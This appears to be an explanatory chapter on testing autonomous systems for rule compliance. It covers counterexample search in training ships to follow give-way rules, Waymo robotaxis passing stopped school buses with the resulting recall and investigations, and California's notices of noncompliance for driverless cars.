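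The weakest assumption is that the encounters are independent. If the 1,000 encounters took place at ten junctions, and the policy's failures depend on junction layout, the effective sample size is ten rather than 1,000. Zero failures at ten junctions are consistent with a fault at up to 26 per cent of junctions. The results also apply only to the software version tested, and an update can invalidate them.

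### Searching for rule-breaking encounters

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. Falsification searches for situations in which a system violates a given formula. Müller and colleagues, who trained ships with a penalty calculated from the give-way formulas, built such a search into the training.

In every round, their program draws 16 random starting positions for the trained ship and another ship. For each, it searches for a sequence of turns and speed changes by the other ship that makes the trained ship break a give-way rule, and stops after at most 320 attempts. While no rule applies, the search is designed to move the ships toward an encounter in which one would. Once a rule applies, it is designed to reduce the margin by which the trained ship complies until that margin turns negative. The other ship must also follow the rules, so it cannot create a violation by breaking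 them. The program adds the encounters to a pool of 1,024 and discards the oldest, so the agent always trains on recent weaknesses.

Müller and colleagues compared three search methods with ordinary training on random encounters, using ten random seeds for each. They tested every agent on 10,000 random encounters and on 10,000 that the searches had produced:

| | Ordinary training | Training with the three searches |
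|---|---|---|
| **Random encounters** | | |
| A give-way rule came to apply | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Complied when it applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Complied, all encounters | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| **Encounters from the searches** | | |
| A give-way rule came to apply | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Complied when it applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

When a rule applied in a random encounter, the agents trained with a search broke it about half as often as those trained without one. But they also got into more situations where a rule applied, so violations per hundred encounters fell only from 4.3 to between 3.4 and 3.7. An officer on another ship can use the violation rate when a rule applies to judge how likely the trained ship is to give way. The rate per hundred encounters measures how many violations the fleet would commit on the same routes.

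Müller and colleagues attribute the severe loss in successful trips to a trade-off between reaching the goal and making large evasive manoeuvres, but the set-up may have exaggerated the loss. Each scenario lasts 20 minutes. A ship moving at 10 m/s, the highest speed without a penalty, needs nearly 17 minutes to cover a typical distance of 10 kilometres in a straight line, so a wide detour can easily use up the remaining time. The team had also tuned the learning settings over 90 runs of ordinary training and reused them unchanged for the other training methods.

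Compliance improved greatly and consistently across the three searches, which is good evidence that counterexamples help. It is weaker evidence of compliance with the COLREGs, because the same formula set the penalty, guided the search and scored the test. The second test set came from the pools the agents had trained on, although each agent's own pool supplied only about one in thirty of the encounters.

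Even the best of these agents failed in one out of ten random encounters where the rules applied. If compliance has to be certain, Müller and colleagues recommend adding a safeguard that blocks violations.

Engineers need to test a policy on random encounters to estimate how often it fails. To learn how it fails, they also need to search for encounters that cause failures. The failure rate on those encounters doesn't predict the rate in service, because the search picks the hardest cases it can find. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove compliance, since a different method or more attempts might have found some.

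### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly failed to stop, and official documents record much of what happened.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

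On 20 November, the Austin school district, which had cameras on its buses, asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off. Four days later, NHTSA emailed Waymo, citing 19 documented incidents in the city and asking whether the company had complied, had fixed the software or was planning a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district's spokesman told CBS News that Waymo had refused to stop driving at those hours and that the number of citations had reached 20 by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

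Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December and gave its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company traced the fault to a software release of 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Its engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses, and the company installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of no collisions but linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November.

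Those 12 citations can't account for all 20 that the Austin district reported. The August release may not explain every case in Atlanta either. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases since May, some of which may predate the release.

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that he believed the update had made the cars better than human drivers at this task. The incidents continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes one on 12 January 2026 in Austin:

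1. A Waymo car with no passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children.
2. Three other vehicles drove past the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle drove past, and the assistant answered "No".
5. The Waymo car passed the bus with its stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

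Five human drivers broke the same law at the same bus, so Peña's comparison with human drivers has some basis. But the car had stopped correctly and moved off after a person gave it the wrong answer. The November fix dealt with a different problem and could not have corrected that answer. The board has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects its final report to take one to two years.

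By late January, the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo vehicles, according to Education Week (2026). Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported another on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's fix had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and had received no citations since March.

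That reply is encouraging but hard to weigh. The period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and citations give only a minimum number of failures because a camera or an officer must record each violation. Without the number of stopped buses that the cars met, nobody can calculate an upper limit for the failure rate. The recall report also lacks that number. Its 12 citations in seven weeks, at two million miles a week, amount to one in roughly 1.2 million miles, but that low rate doesn't show how often the cars failed when they met a stopped school bus. If they met 200 in those seven weeks, they failed at least 6 per cent of the time, and if they met 20,000, at least 0.06 per cent.

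In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked what criteria the car or a remote assistant uses to decide that the car may proceed, and how Waymo monitors whether its cars obey the signals on buses.

### What Waymo has disclosed about the rule

Waymo's recall report is the main public account of how its software handles the duty to stop for a school bus. The software yields to school buses and also has features to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, which Waymo says include public buses and school buses. After the August release changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior, it sometimes classified a car that was yielding to a school bus as obstructing that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. With the fix, avoiding obstruction no longer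 takes priority over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo does not say in the report whether engineers programmed the duty to stop, penalized violations in a planner, or trained a policy to follow it. It describes no reward, penalty or training data, so the case is not evidence of a badly designed reward. Waymo describes a conflict between two sensible aims in which the system put the wrong one first.

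By Waymo's account, the features for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour until a change to the prediction software triggered it. Tests of the prediction software alone could have passed. Engineers therefore need to rerun the whole set of legal encounters on the complete system before every release, including those that seem unrelated to the change. When a remote assistant can influence the outcome, the tests should include wrong answers from the assistant.

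### California's notices of noncompliance

Until July 2026, police in California could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because the law required a licensed person to receive the citation. In 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after it made an illegal U-turn, but they could not issue a ticket because it had no driver.

Under California rules based on a 2024 state law, an officer who observes an alleged traffic violation by an autonomous vehicle can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that the notice is coming, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. The DMV then reviews the incident. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times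 (*Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026) that the notices go to the manufacturer because it is responsible for correcting the behaviour. If it can't, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. The DMV can also limit where and how fast a fleet drives.

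This arrangement suits automated vehicles better than a fine for each offence would, because a software correction can change the behaviour of the whole fleet, whereas a ticket is meant to change one driver's habits. Each notice also gives engineers a counterexample from someone who has never seen their rule checker. But a notice records one officer's view of an alleged violation, so a lawyer should review it before they add it to a test set or use it in training.

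In November 2026, the DMV took a much stronger measure and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding that the cars posed an "imminent hazard". The incidents behind the ban took place in construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo had already suspended freeway driving because of that problem and began to resume it on 25 June after a software recall, as its report to NHTSA (2026) records. The ban shows that the regulator is willing to restrict a fleet, but it is not evidence that the new notices work.

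The notices will undercount violations, because an officer has to see the violation. They will also make a large fleet look worse than a small one that breaks the rules at the same rate. The DMV could correct for fleet size by requiring manufacturers to report how often each rule applied to their cars, as NHTSA did for school buses.
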